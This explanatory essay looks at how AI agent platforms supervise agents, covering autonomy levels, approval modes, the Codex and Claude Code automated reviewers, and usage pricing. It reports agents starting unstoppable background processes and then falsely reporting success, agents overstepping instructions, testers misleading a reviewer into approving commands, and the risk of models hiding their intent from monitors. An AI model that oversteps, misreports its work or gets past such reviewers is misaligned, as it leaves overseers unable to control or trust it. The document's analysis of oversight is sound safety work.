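# Why AI agent platforms keep a human supervisor, and what unsupervised delegation would require

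## What it means to supervise an agent or delegate a goal to it

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop, choosing and using software tools until it finishes a task, fails or someone stops it. Companies sell agents that write software, repair cloud services and file expense claims. An agent runs commands, edits files and sends messages itself, often dozens of times for one request, whereas a chatbot's mistakes have no effect until a person acts on them. Commercial platforms have mostly kept a person in charge of agents' work, and two explanations for this are common. One is that agents share computers, data and accounts with people who never agreed to the risk. The other is that a runaway agent can spend money or do damage before anyone notices. Both explanations are plausible, but they are hard to test without distinguishing the several meanings of "supervision", "shared" and "runaway".

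### The agent loop

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts: the model; a harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model; the tools; and the environment, meaning the files, websites and systems the agent can reach. The program that runs the loop is usually called a harness too. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how that program works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow much the same pattern.

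Suppose a company's billing service has begun to reject card payments, and an engineer types a request to fix it. The harness combines the request with standing instructions and a list of tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which requests one action, such as reading the service's error log. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The prompt now includes the log, which shows that the service has been running out of memory since last night's release. Later calls might open a configuration file, correct a memory setting, restart the service and make a test payment. A smaller worked example in Anthropic's developer documentation follows the same pattern. The agent runs a set of tests and sees three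 fail, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that they pass.

Nothing in the loop itself checks the outcome. It ends when a reply contains no tool call, whether or not payments are going through.

The prompt also grows with every call, and Bolin notes that one request can lead to hundreds of calls. Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If the first prompt holds 10,000 tokens and each call adds 1,000, the harness sends a total of 10,000(n + 1) + 500n(n + 1) tokens over n calls. That is about 6 million for a hundred calls and 22 million for two hundred. Providers use caching to reuse the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, so the computation needed to run the model grows roughly linearly. When the prompt nears the model's maximum length, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic cautions that specific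 instructions from early in the session may be lost when this happens. An engineer who began with "leave the customer table alone" would want to store that rule where the harness will add it to every request.

### From approval to delegation

Some steps in the billing repair can do more harm than others. Reading a log harms nobody, but a restart interrupts every customer who is paying at that moment, and re-running last night's failed charges could bill some people twice.

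Microsoft documents a cloud-maintenance agent that does almost exactly this job. In its default Review mode, the agent investigates a slow service, proposes a restart, warns that this may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and waits for a person to press Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the service and reports afterwards. Microsoft separates the choice of mode from permissions, which determine whether the agent can reach the service. Even in Autonomous mode, an agent without the necessary access has to stop and ask a person for it.

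When an engineer delegates a goal to an agent, the engineer names an outcome, such as keeping billing working over the weekend, and the agent chooses every step with nobody following the work. This is broader than letting an agent restart one service. If the agent finds a batch of failed charges on Saturday night, it has to decide whether "working" includes collecting them, because the engineer never said. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) calls the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap."

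No sharp point separates supervision from delegation. In a talk on governing such systems, OpenAI staff defined "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can adaptively achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct human supervision, and they rejected any yes-or-no test for being an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides the range into five levels according to the user's remaining role. The paper illustrates them with a request for a report on generative AI and the US economy; the billing repair replaces that example here.

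| Level | User's role | The billing repair | Control the design must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The engineer diagnoses and plans; the agent helps on request | A request or approval before each action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Engineer and agent divide the work, and the engineer can take over any step | Transfer of control both ways; a shared view of progress |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks which fix the engineer prefers | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
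| L4 | Approver | The agent stops only when stuck or before a risky step, such as re-running charges | Approval requests for consequential actions, on conditions the user can set |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the engineer can read its logs | An emergency off switch |

Scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. It also compares the idea with the levels used for self-driving cars.

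Feng and colleagues' central argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple program that does sums all day in the background, unwatched, has a high one. On this view, supervision remains as models improve until somebody decides to remove it. As of mid-2025, few had done so. Every commercial product among the essay's examples sits at L4 or below, and both L5 examples, Voyager and The AI Scientist, are research systems. Feng and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, not as a survey of the market.

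Their proposed test of autonomy fits the argument less well. An evaluator runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adds help in stages until the agent reaches a target success rate, and assigns the level from the amount of help. An agent that succeeds alone counts as L5. This test measures how much help an agent needs, which is close to capability, while the definition concerns how much involvement the designer built in. The two can differ widely, and much of the debate about supervision concerns that difference.

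Feng and colleagues' levels also allow the user to be another AI system, so an agent could still count as L4 if a second model, rather than a person, approves its risky steps. An L5 agent whose owner watches the log, ready to shut it off, has more human supervision in the ordinary sense than an L4 agent whose owner is away.

### Four ways to supervise

Approving each action is the most visible form of supervision. The person sees a permission prompt before the restart and can refuse it. But Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts when a task takes dozens of actions, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's web edition of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns of "meaningless rubber stamping" at L4. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every action as impossible once chains of actions grow long enough.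 Some designs instead ask the person to approve a whole plan once. That suits the billing repair if the cause is known at the start, but works poorly if the agent discovers the cause halfway through.

A person can instead let the agent run, watching it and interrupting when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts this as supervision because the person is in a position to intervene when it matters. The agent can help by stopping to ask when a request is unclear. This works only if the person is present and can follow what is happening. Even then, they may be too late to stop some actions, such as a restart, which takes effect in the time it takes to read a line of the log.

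Reviewing the finished result takes the least attention. The engineer reads the changed configuration file on Monday and reverses the change if it is wrong. This is often the best arrangement for a file, since the review covers the whole change at once, but it comes too late to stop an agent from billing customers twice.

The remaining form needs nobody present during the work. The engineer sets limits beforehand on which files and accounts the agent can reach, how long it may run and how much it may spend. One such limit is a sandbox, a technical boundary around the files, networks and programs the agent can reach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds automatic expiry for agents that lose contact with the system that started them, and ceilings on the number of helper agents, the rate of calls and the use of resources. But a limit can stop the agent at a bad point in the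 work. In Anthropic's test-fixing example, a cap of two turns would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. On the billing service, a badly placed cap could end the run after the configuration change and before the restart. Spending can also go slightly over its cap, because Anthropic's software compares the two only after each response arrives. The last response can take spending over the cap, and so can any helper agents still running.

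A person can combine these forms of supervision, and can stop one while continuing the others. This distinction has mattered more since 2026, when leading coding agents began letting a second model approve actions in a person's place, as in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. An engineer who no longer approves each command may still watch the agent, review the result and set the limits.

### What "shared" and "runaway" can mean

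Agents share computing capacity with other people, such as a provider's servers or a company's cloud quota, and they also work on shared data, accounts and services. An agent that queries a billing database thousands of times can slow it for everyone without changing a record. Quotas and prices are the natural remedy for this, and a permission prompt does little because each query looks harmless by itself. But quotas and prices do little to stop an agent from deleting a customer table that the finance department uses every morning, since the deletion takes almost no computing power. Protecting shared data calls for restricted access, backups or a person who can refuse the action.

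"Runaway" also has two meanings. In the milder one, an agent keeps repeating itself and the bill climbs. *Bounded Loops* (2026) argues for a spending ceiling because nobody can know the cost of a run before it starts. In the other, a program the agent started keeps running after the agent's own loop has ended. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes tests in which researchers tried to draw agents into endless loops. Some of the agents started background programs with no stopping condition on their owner's server, then reported success. A limit on the agent's turns would not have stopped these programs. The tests show that this failure is possible but provide little evidence of how common it is, since the researchers were trying to cause trouble and one of their attempts ended with the agent exiting cleanly.

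The more alarming case is an agent that takes a chain of harmful actions faster than a person can react. Spending is a poor warning sign here, because the whole chain may cost only a few cents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that emergency off switches and rollbacks might not work against agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale, and that some actions may be impossible to undo. Watching an agent and interrupting it is least effective in this case, so the remaining options are to stop a harmful action before it happens or to ensure the agent is never able to take it.

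### AutoGPT

In March 2023, Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that had OpenAI's GPT-4 model break a user's goal into subtasks and carry them out. By default, it asked the user for approval. Under the original instructions from Richards's company, Significant Gravitas, typing "y" authorised one command, "y -N" authorised the next N, and "n" ended the program. A "continuous mode" removed the prompts, but the developers advised against using it, warning that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". A later guide kept the warning and listed a setting that limits the number of continuous runs.

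TechTarget's *What is AutoGPT?* describes an agent that gets caught in loops or drifts off task, so that research on waterproof shoes might turn into research on shoelaces. These errors cost users money because each step needed a new paid call to GPT-4, at three cents or more per thousand input tokens, and the developers told users to set spending limits with OpenAI. Little of this involved other people's systems. AutoGPT typically ran on its user's own computer and at the user's expense, but it still prompted the user for approval. One hobbyist project is limited evidence, but it suggests that waste and unreliability were reason enough to supervise an agent, even when no shared databases were involved.

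### The question for the evidence

A rough calculation shows how each explanation affects the case for review. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, D the damage if it goes ahead, m the share of harmful actions the reviewer misses, and c the cost of reviewing one action. Review is worthwhile when p × D × (1 − m) is greater than c. Shared data raises D because more people bear the damage. Speed also raises D, and it raises m for anyone who is only watching. Neither raises p, which depends on how reliable the model is and on whether an attacker can mislead it with instructions hidden in the material it reads (prompt injection).

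These explanations make different predictions. If people supervise agents because of shared infrastructure, they should be willing to leave agents unsupervised on isolated copies, but not where other people's data is in reach. If they supervise because of runaway processes, hard caps and a dependable way to undo mistakes should make supervision unnecessary. If people still supervise agents with all these safeguards in place, there must be another cause. The agent may be wrong too often, or the law or an employer may require a named person to answer for the result. There may also be no way to tell whether the result is right. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* reports a Google DeepMind proposal that no one should assign a task unless its outcome can be verified automatically. A test payment can verify that billing works again, but not that the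 agent charged every customer correctly over the weekend. The evidence has to show whether shared infrastructure and runaway processes explain why people still supervise agents, or whether these other causes matter more.

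## When current platforms make an agent stop for approval

In mid-2025, Feng and colleagues illustrated their five levels of autonomy but placed no commercial product at L5, where the user only observes. By the end of the year, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, rated Perplexity's Deep Research tool at L5 and the company's Comet browser between L4 and L5. A high rating does not necessarily mean that a tool is dangerous. Deep Research reads web pages and writes a report, so it can run unwatched without altering anyone's records. Comet clicks, types and moves between pages for its user, so its mistakes can take effect before the user has read anything.

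### Thirty products at the end of 2025

Staufer and colleagues describe 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025, with 45 fields for each. They used only public material, such as documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers, and did not test how any agent behaves. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries but gave substantive comments on only four products. The entries therefore record what companies have published, and a product marked "None found" for a feature may still have it.

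How much the user does depends heavily on the type of product. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications, and the assistants among them mostly sit between L1 and L3. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message. But while an ordinary question to ChatGPT is L1, ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites from the same chat window, reaches L4 and asks for approval at steps such as a checkout. Staufer and colleagues point out that users may not realise which of their requests will trigger real-world actions.

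The five browser agents generally operate at L4 or L5. After sending a request to Comet or Browser Use's agent, a user cannot take part until the agent finishes. Five of the 30 products have this limitation. OpenAI's Atlas browser, at L2 to L4, allows more user involvement.

The other 13 products are enterprise platforms, on which companies build agents for business tasks. Before deployment, someone lays out the agent's triggers, permitted actions and guardrails on a visual canvas, which is L1 or L2 work. After deployment, the agent often runs at L3 to L5. On six of the platforms (Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit), an event such as a new email or a database change can start the agent, which then works without human involvement. For example, a billing agent could start when a payment fails at 3 a.m. and follow rules an employee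 set weeks earlier.

Companies document some controls far more often than others:

| Control | Products, of 30 | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before sensitive operations such as file edits and commands | 3 | Developer tools |
| Approval only for high-risk steps, such as logins and payments | 4 | Browser agents |
| A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 | Includes ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Opera Neon |
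| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 | All types |
| No documented way to stop an agent that runs autonomously | 4 | Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx, n8n |
| A detailed record of the agent's actions | 10 | Varies widely |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 | Mainly developer tools and browser agents |

These figures support only a weak form of the claim that most platforms keep a person in charge. Five products give the user little chance to intervene during a run, and six can run on triggers with nobody involved. Together these groups contain at most eleven products, so in at least 19 of the 30 a person has some part to play while the agent works. Two of the trigger-driven platforms, IBM watsonx and n8n, are also among the four products with no documented stop control. Some enterprise platforms only let users stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

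The selection of products probably makes supervision look rarer than it is. To qualify, an agent had to reach at least L2 and make three or more tool calls by itself, and tools that only write code were excluded. Each product was rated on the most capable version that a customer could readily set up, which may be more autonomous than the version most customers use. Every product also counts equally, regardless of how many people use it.

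The enterprise platforms don't fit well with the idea that shared data explains supervision. Eight of the 13 update customer records or work through connections to the systems that hold them, which many employees depend on, yet enterprise agents run with nobody present more often than agents in any other group. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise agents tend to have a more constrained set of actions than other agents, so companies seem willing to leave an agent alone with shared data when it can do only a few things to it. It is harder to tell whether these limits are good enough, because seven of the 13 platforms describe guardrails that the customer may set up but no sandbox or other containment.

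Requiring a person to approve individual actions was more common in developer tools than in agents generally. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began using a second model to handle those approvals in two such tools, Codex and Claude Code.

### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what a command can access, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop for approval. On an engineer's own computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox. With the usual settings, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands in the current project folder without asking. It cannot write elsewhere, and its commands have no network access.

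A few places inside the project stay read-only, including the folders that hold the version history and Codex's own configuration, so the agent cannot loosen its own restrictions or destroy the record the engineer would need to reverse its edits. If the project has no version history, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode. The version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers works in an isolated container. Passwords and keys are available while the container is being prepared, and the system removes them before the agent starts.

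In the billing repair, Codex could open a saved copy of the error log, correct the memory setting and run local tests without approval. Restarting the live service requires network access, so the sandbox blocks the command and Codex requests permission to run it outside the sandbox. Under the defaults that OpenAI documented in May 2026, this request goes to the engineer. If the engineer changes one line of the configuration file, it goes instead to Auto-review, a separate Codex agent that only decides on such requests.

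OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the change as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant." The sandbox's limits stay the same, and the reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise have waited for a person. Some requests still go to the user, including requests to let Codex operate another application through the computer's screen.

The reviewer assesses how risky the action is and how clearly the user authorised it. For example, an engineer who types "restart the billing service" authorises a restart more clearly than one who types "fix billing". Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the written policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs enough authorisation from the user, and no rule may forbid it. The reviewer refuses critical-risk actions. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action does not run.

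After a denial, the working agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround. It must find a materially safer method or ask the user. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy does not let users overrule it on that kind of action. Because a company can write its own section of the policy, Auto-review can enforce the employer's rules on an engineer, in addition to keeping the agent within the rules the engineer sets.

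*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times, so Auto-review cut interruptions by a factor of 240 in this sample. The proportions vary with the task and with how a team has set up its sandbox, according to the paper.

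In the snapshot, nearly 93 per cent of the actions never reached the reviewer, so their safety depends on the sandbox boundary and any later checks. A wrong memory setting would go unreviewed because it is an ordinary edit to a project file. Trębacz and colleagues raise a more worrying case, in which a model that is strategically hiding its intent causes damage inside the sandbox or writes a request that looks harmless. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk and do not offer Auto-review as a defence against it.

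OpenAI applies further controls when its own engineers use Codex. OpenAI (2026) reported in May that it requires Codex to stay inside the sandbox, that employees cannot override this setting, and that it has turned Auto-review on. A network policy permits expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex also logs users' requests, approval decisions and the results of tool calls. When a security alert goes off, another AI agent reads these logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

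### Claude Code applies rules, then a classifier

Claude Code began with a stricter default. Until 2026, it asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). In auto mode, most of those requests go to an automated reviewer that Anthropic calls a classifier, but several checks come first.

Permission rules apply first. A user or administrator can write rules that deny, allow or ask about particular tools and commands. A deny rule blocks the action in every mode, and an ask rule prompts a person for approval even in auto mode. An allow rule lets the action through, but auto mode suspends allow rules that are too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes users who had allowed every command that runs Python, even though a Python program can do almost anything. Such rules would let the most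 dangerous commands skip the classifier. They take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

Built-in exemptions come next. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files freely and edit files inside the project, where the engineer can inspect and reverse the changes through version control. The corrected memory setting would be allowed at this point, as it would be in Codex.

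The classifier handles the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and files beyond the project folder. The two products differ most here. Codex can let an agent run local commands without review because the sandbox contains their effects. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, but auto mode does not require one, so the classifier must judge many commands that Codex would confine.

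The classifier checks actions in two stages. In the first, it gives a yes-or-no answer and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, so only the rest need the slower, more expensive reasoning. In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. The second stage reduced that to 0.4 per cent but let through a few more of the dangerous actions.

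Much of the classifier's work is deciding what the user has agreed to. Under Anthropic's instructions, agreeing to a goal does not mean agreeing to every action that would serve it. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. *Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's current documentation for the product, lists production deployments and changes to shared infrastructure among the actions the classifier blocks by default. In the billing repair, an engineer who asked only for working payments would probably find the restart blocked until they explicitly asked for it.

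The same list partly supports both common explanations for supervision. It covers commands on a shared computing cluster that would affect other users' jobs, and bulk deletion from shared temporary folders. It also covers starting another agent loop without human approval or a sandbox, a direct precaution against a runaway process. But many entries would make sense on a computer with one user and no connection to a company's systems. For instance, the classifier blocks commands that would discard the engineer's unsaved work or print a live password into a file. And because the entries describe kinds of action, not running totals, an agent could keep repeating a harmless but costly call without matching any entry.

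When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. A scripted run has nobody to ask, so the program stops. Claude Code also blocks an action if the server that should review it doesn't return a decision.

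These stopping rules lead to different results from OpenAI's over a long run. If a reviewer denied every sixth request, Codex could continue indefinitely, because no stretch of 50 reviews would contain more than nine denials, which is below its limit of ten. Claude Code would return control to the person at the twentieth denial, after 120 reviews. But a cumulative limit can also stop an agent that is doing nothing wrong. At the 0.4 per cent rate of mistaken blocks from Anthropic's test, such an agent would reach the limit of twenty denials after about 5,000 tool calls.

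Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although the agent will still ask if the user's instructions call for it. An engineer who switches from manual approval therefore tends to have fewer chances to step in, losing both the prompts before each action and some of the questions that would have shown the agent had misunderstood.

### What the reviewer reads

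Claude Code sends Anthropic's classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the results of those calls. The classifier would receive the engineer's request to get billing working again and the agent's proposed restart of a service, but not what the agent found in the error log or its explanation of why a restart would help.

Withholding the agent's reasoning from the classifier keeps the agent from persuading it to approve an unauthorised step. A model trying to finish a task may produce a plausible excuse, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved the step earlier, and the classifier might accept that excuse if it read it. Removing the results of tool calls protects the classifier from instructions that an attacker has planted in files or web pages. If a file contains an instruction to send the company's passwords to an outside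 address, the classifier never reads it, but can still recognise that the user did not ask the agent to send passwords.

The agent does read the file, so Anthropic added a separate check that scans incoming material for signs of prompt injection and attaches a warning when it finds them. An attack succeeds only if the attacker's instructions get past this scan, the agent follows them, and a classifier that never received them allows the resulting action.

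Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. Adding the agent's messages and tool results worsened its performance on a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly requested. The 52 cases are enough to guide a design but too few to settle how much a reviewer should read in general.

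Because the classifier receives so little information, it cannot check where a detail came from. Suppose the agent has restored the billing service and proposes to re-run last night's failed charges for 300 named customers. The classifier receives the command with the 300 names but not the database query that produced them, so it cannot determine whether those customers' payments failed or the agent used the wrong list. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness and accepts it in exchange for better resistance to prompt injection.

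In OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, the reviewer receives the relevant results of tool calls and the updates that the agent shows to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks of its own, though OpenAI says it rarely does. This reviewer could compare the 300 names with the query. But a persuasive, mistaken update from the agent or an attacker's text inside an error log could also influence its decision. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

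Anthropic has since given its classifier some additional evidence. By August 2026, the classifier could take into account whether a code repository was public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. These facts about the environment do not depend on the agent's account of it.

When an agent hands part of a task to a helper, its orders would look like a user's instructions to a classifier watching only the helper. Claude Code therefore checks the assignment at the handoff, when it can still compare it with what the person asked for. It then checks the helper's actions before the results come back, in case something the helper read has misled it.

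### From an option to the default

Both companies introduced automated review as an opt-in feature. Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. OpenAI followed with Auto-review in late April. Anthropic opened auto mode to all Claude Code users on 10 July.

The larger step came in August, when Anthropic made automated review the default. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that new Claude Code sessions on the Team plan and the two individual plans, Pro and Max, began in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had already set a different default could keep it. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would make the same change the next week for new sessions on those plans, extending automated review beyond software development.

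Auto mode became the default later for large organisations. In August it was still optional for Enterprise customers, and for those who pay for Claude by use or reach it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic said it wanted to give administrators time to review the change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed all of these customers as starting in manual mode.

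That exception no longer applies to Claude Code itself. According to the documentation at the start of December 2026, auto mode is the default in the terminal and the VS Code editor from version 2.1.283 onward, on every plan and through every provider. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, noted the change on 23 November and warned that teams might have updated without realising their approval settings had loosened. Administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation, and Enterprise customers on older versions still start in manual mode. For the other Claude apps, Anthropic promised in October to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

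Scripted runs, in which another program starts Claude Code with no engineer at the keyboard, are an exception and begin in manual mode. Because nobody is there to answer a prompt, whoever writes the script must decide beforehand which actions to permit. Anthropic suggests an exact list of allowed tools for automated software tests, and it requires a container or similar isolation for an agent running with all checks off.

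Other companies' defaults vary. As of May, Codex still sent approval requests to the user unless someone had turned on Auto-review. Microsoft's cloud-maintenance agent waits for approval by default, but the company's Copilot Studio platform lets customers build agents that start on a trigger and finish by themselves. Similarly, at the end of 2025, Google's Gemini chat application waited for the next message, while Gemini Enterprise could run on triggers. Microsoft and Google may have changed their settings since Staufer and colleagues' survey. The survey covered 30 products but not OpenClaw, an agent that people leave running on their own computers, which drew wide attention only in 2026.

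Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though it reported that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did in its tests. The default setting does not enforce this advice. If the engineer's first message says to restart the billing service, the classifier may treat that as consent and allow the restart while customers are paying. An engineer who wants to choose when the restart happens has to write an ask rule for that command or switch back to manual mode before the agent reaches it.

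## How agents that run without pause strain shared computing capacity

Permission prompts exist for safety, but they also save computing capacity, as do the other pauses in a person's work. An engineer who approves each command may take a minute to read it or leave it on the screen over lunch, and the agent puts no load on the provider's servers while it waits. With an automated reviewer, the next call to the model usually follows within seconds. In 2025 and 2026, as more customers left agents running all day, companies that had been selling generous use at a flat price changed their terms.

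### Why flat prices depend on pauses

Someone who chats with a model spends most of the session reading, thinking and typing. If a subscriber sends 30 messages a day and each reply takes ten seconds, the model runs for five minutes a day. If another subscriber leaves an agent running day and night, and tests and other tools take up half that time, the model runs for 12 hours a day, or 144 times as long. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a few such customers can make a flat price hard to sustain. Ten of them would use the model for longer than 990 chat subscribers combined.

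*Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) estimates that subscriptions bring in about 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40 per cent of the computing capacity it uses to run models. On those figures, subscribers use about six times as much capacity per dollar of revenue as other customers. The estimate is rough and comes from outside the company. It also includes ordinary chat, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to agents.

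The strain an agent puts on shared capacity also depends on the time of day, because a provider can't store unused computing time. An agent that works at 3 a.m. may use servers that would otherwise be idle, while the same agent at a busy hour competes with other users for them.

### What a long loop costs

Long runs also cost more per step than short ones, because the prompt grows with every call. Let c be the number of tokens in the first prompt and k the number that each step adds. The first step reads c tokens, the second reads c + k, and the nth reads c + k(n − 1). Over n steps the model reads

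nc + kn(n − 1)/2

tokens. The first term covers the starting prompt, read n times, and the second covers the agent's accumulated work.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of context (c), adds 2,000 tokens at each step (k), and rereads everything at every step. Over 21 steps, it reads equal amounts of starting context and accumulated work. In longer runs, accumulated work makes up most of the reading. The agent reads 11.9 million tokens in a 100-step run and 167.6 million in a 400-step run, about fourteen times as many for four times the steps.

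Caching makes this much cheaper. Megalaa and colleagues explain that providers generally charge slightly more than the normal input price to store new text in a cache, and very little to read it back. The table assumes 1.25 times the normal price for storing and a tenth of it for reading. It also shows the effect of compressing the context after every 100 steps, when the harness replaces the history with a summary and the prompt returns to 20,000 tokens. The amounts are in millions of full-price input tokens, and leave out the model's replies and the cost of writing the summaries.

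| | 100 steps | 400 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history at full price | 11.9 | 167.6 | 14 times |
| With caching | 1.4 | 17.7 | 12 times |
| With compression every 100 steps | 11.9 | 47.6 | 4 times |
| With both | 1.4 | 5.8 | 4 times |

Caching cuts the bill by almost 90% but barely changes how fast it grows, because the customer still pays a little for every cached token at every step, and the number of cached tokens keeps rising. Compression does slow the growth. Supervision can make a run more expensive in one respect. Providers keep cached text for only a limited time, so if an agent waits too long for a person to respond, the customer may have to pay to store its whole history again.

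Some per-token prices also rise with prompt length. OpenClaw, whose software runs agents on several companies' models, lists a Claude model that costs five times as much per token once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. The example above would reach that threshold at its 42nd step. Megalaa and colleagues note that models priced this way typically compress their context before reaching the threshold.

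The design of the loop matters most for an agent that spends its time waiting. Suppose the engineer asks an agent to check the billing service every ten minutes from six on Friday evening until six on Monday morning, for a total of 360 checks. Even if the service works perfectly all weekend, the model reads about 136 million tokens before any caching or compression if each check is a step in a single long conversation, compared with 7.2 million if each check starts afresh.

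### From weekly limits to metered prices

In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly usage limits for Claude Code, which already had a limit over a five-hour window. The five-hour limit catches short, intense bursts, and the weekly limit catches heavy use that continues for days (Vonk, 2026). In the announcement, reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic expected the new limits, due in late August, to affect less than 5 per cent of subscribers. Some customers were running Claude Code around the clock, and one had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan", where even $20,000 would be a hundred times the monthly fee.

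Under those limits, VentureBeat reports, most subscribers to the $200 plan could still expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, and 24 to 40 hours of the more expensive Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so the Sonnet allowance could keep at least one agent running day and night. Customers who ran out could buy more at the per-token rates of Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs call its models. Anthropic also complained of account sharing and reselling, so some of the heavy use may have come from several people using one login.

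The same problem recurred with OpenClaw in April 2026. The program is free, but its agent needs a model, and many users supplied one through a Claude subscription. Anthropic then said users could no longer use subscriptions to run OpenClaw and other outside agent tools. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*, users could still run those tools on Claude if they paid through the API or a pay-as-you-go scheme. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said its subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", and that the company was prioritizing customers of its own products and API.

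One of those patterns was OpenClaw's heartbeat, which wakes the agent at intervals, like the weekend checks on the billing service. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, wrote on Hacker News as steipete that he had made OpenClaw switch off the heartbeat and other token-heavy features when it ran through Claude's command-line program. Cherny had said publicly that Anthropic allowed this kind of use, but Steinberger found that Anthropic still blocked parts of OpenClaw's standing instructions.

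Anthropic has since softened the rule. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said on 15 June that outside apps still drew on subscription limits and that the company had paused a planned change to how it treated such use. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to several plans, which gives subscribers some metered use for their own agents.

GitHub, which hosts software projects and sells the coding assistant Copilot, went further and ended flat pricing for most agent work. GitHub (2026) said that a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost a user the same amount, and that it had been covering much of the difference. From 1 June, a $10 monthly plan came with $10 of credits, which Copilot uses up at published rates per token. Code completions, the short suggestions that appear while someone types, remained unmetered, and the person's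 typing still limits how quickly they are generated. Shortly before announcing the change, GitHub had tightened individual plans and paused some business sign-ups to keep the service reliable, and it promised to loosen usage limits once metering began.

Subscribers to the top plan for Antigravity, Google's coding platform, noticed in March that Claude models were taking days to become available again. The plan's description had promised no weekly limit. In *[Ultra] Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, a thread on Google's forum, one subscriber reported that the company had changed the wording to "Highest weekly rate limits".

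By early October, OpenAI had halved the usage allowed on its $200 plan, Megalaa and colleagues report. In November it emailed Codex users to say that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, points out that the email gave no figures, although customers would now reach their limits sooner for the same price.

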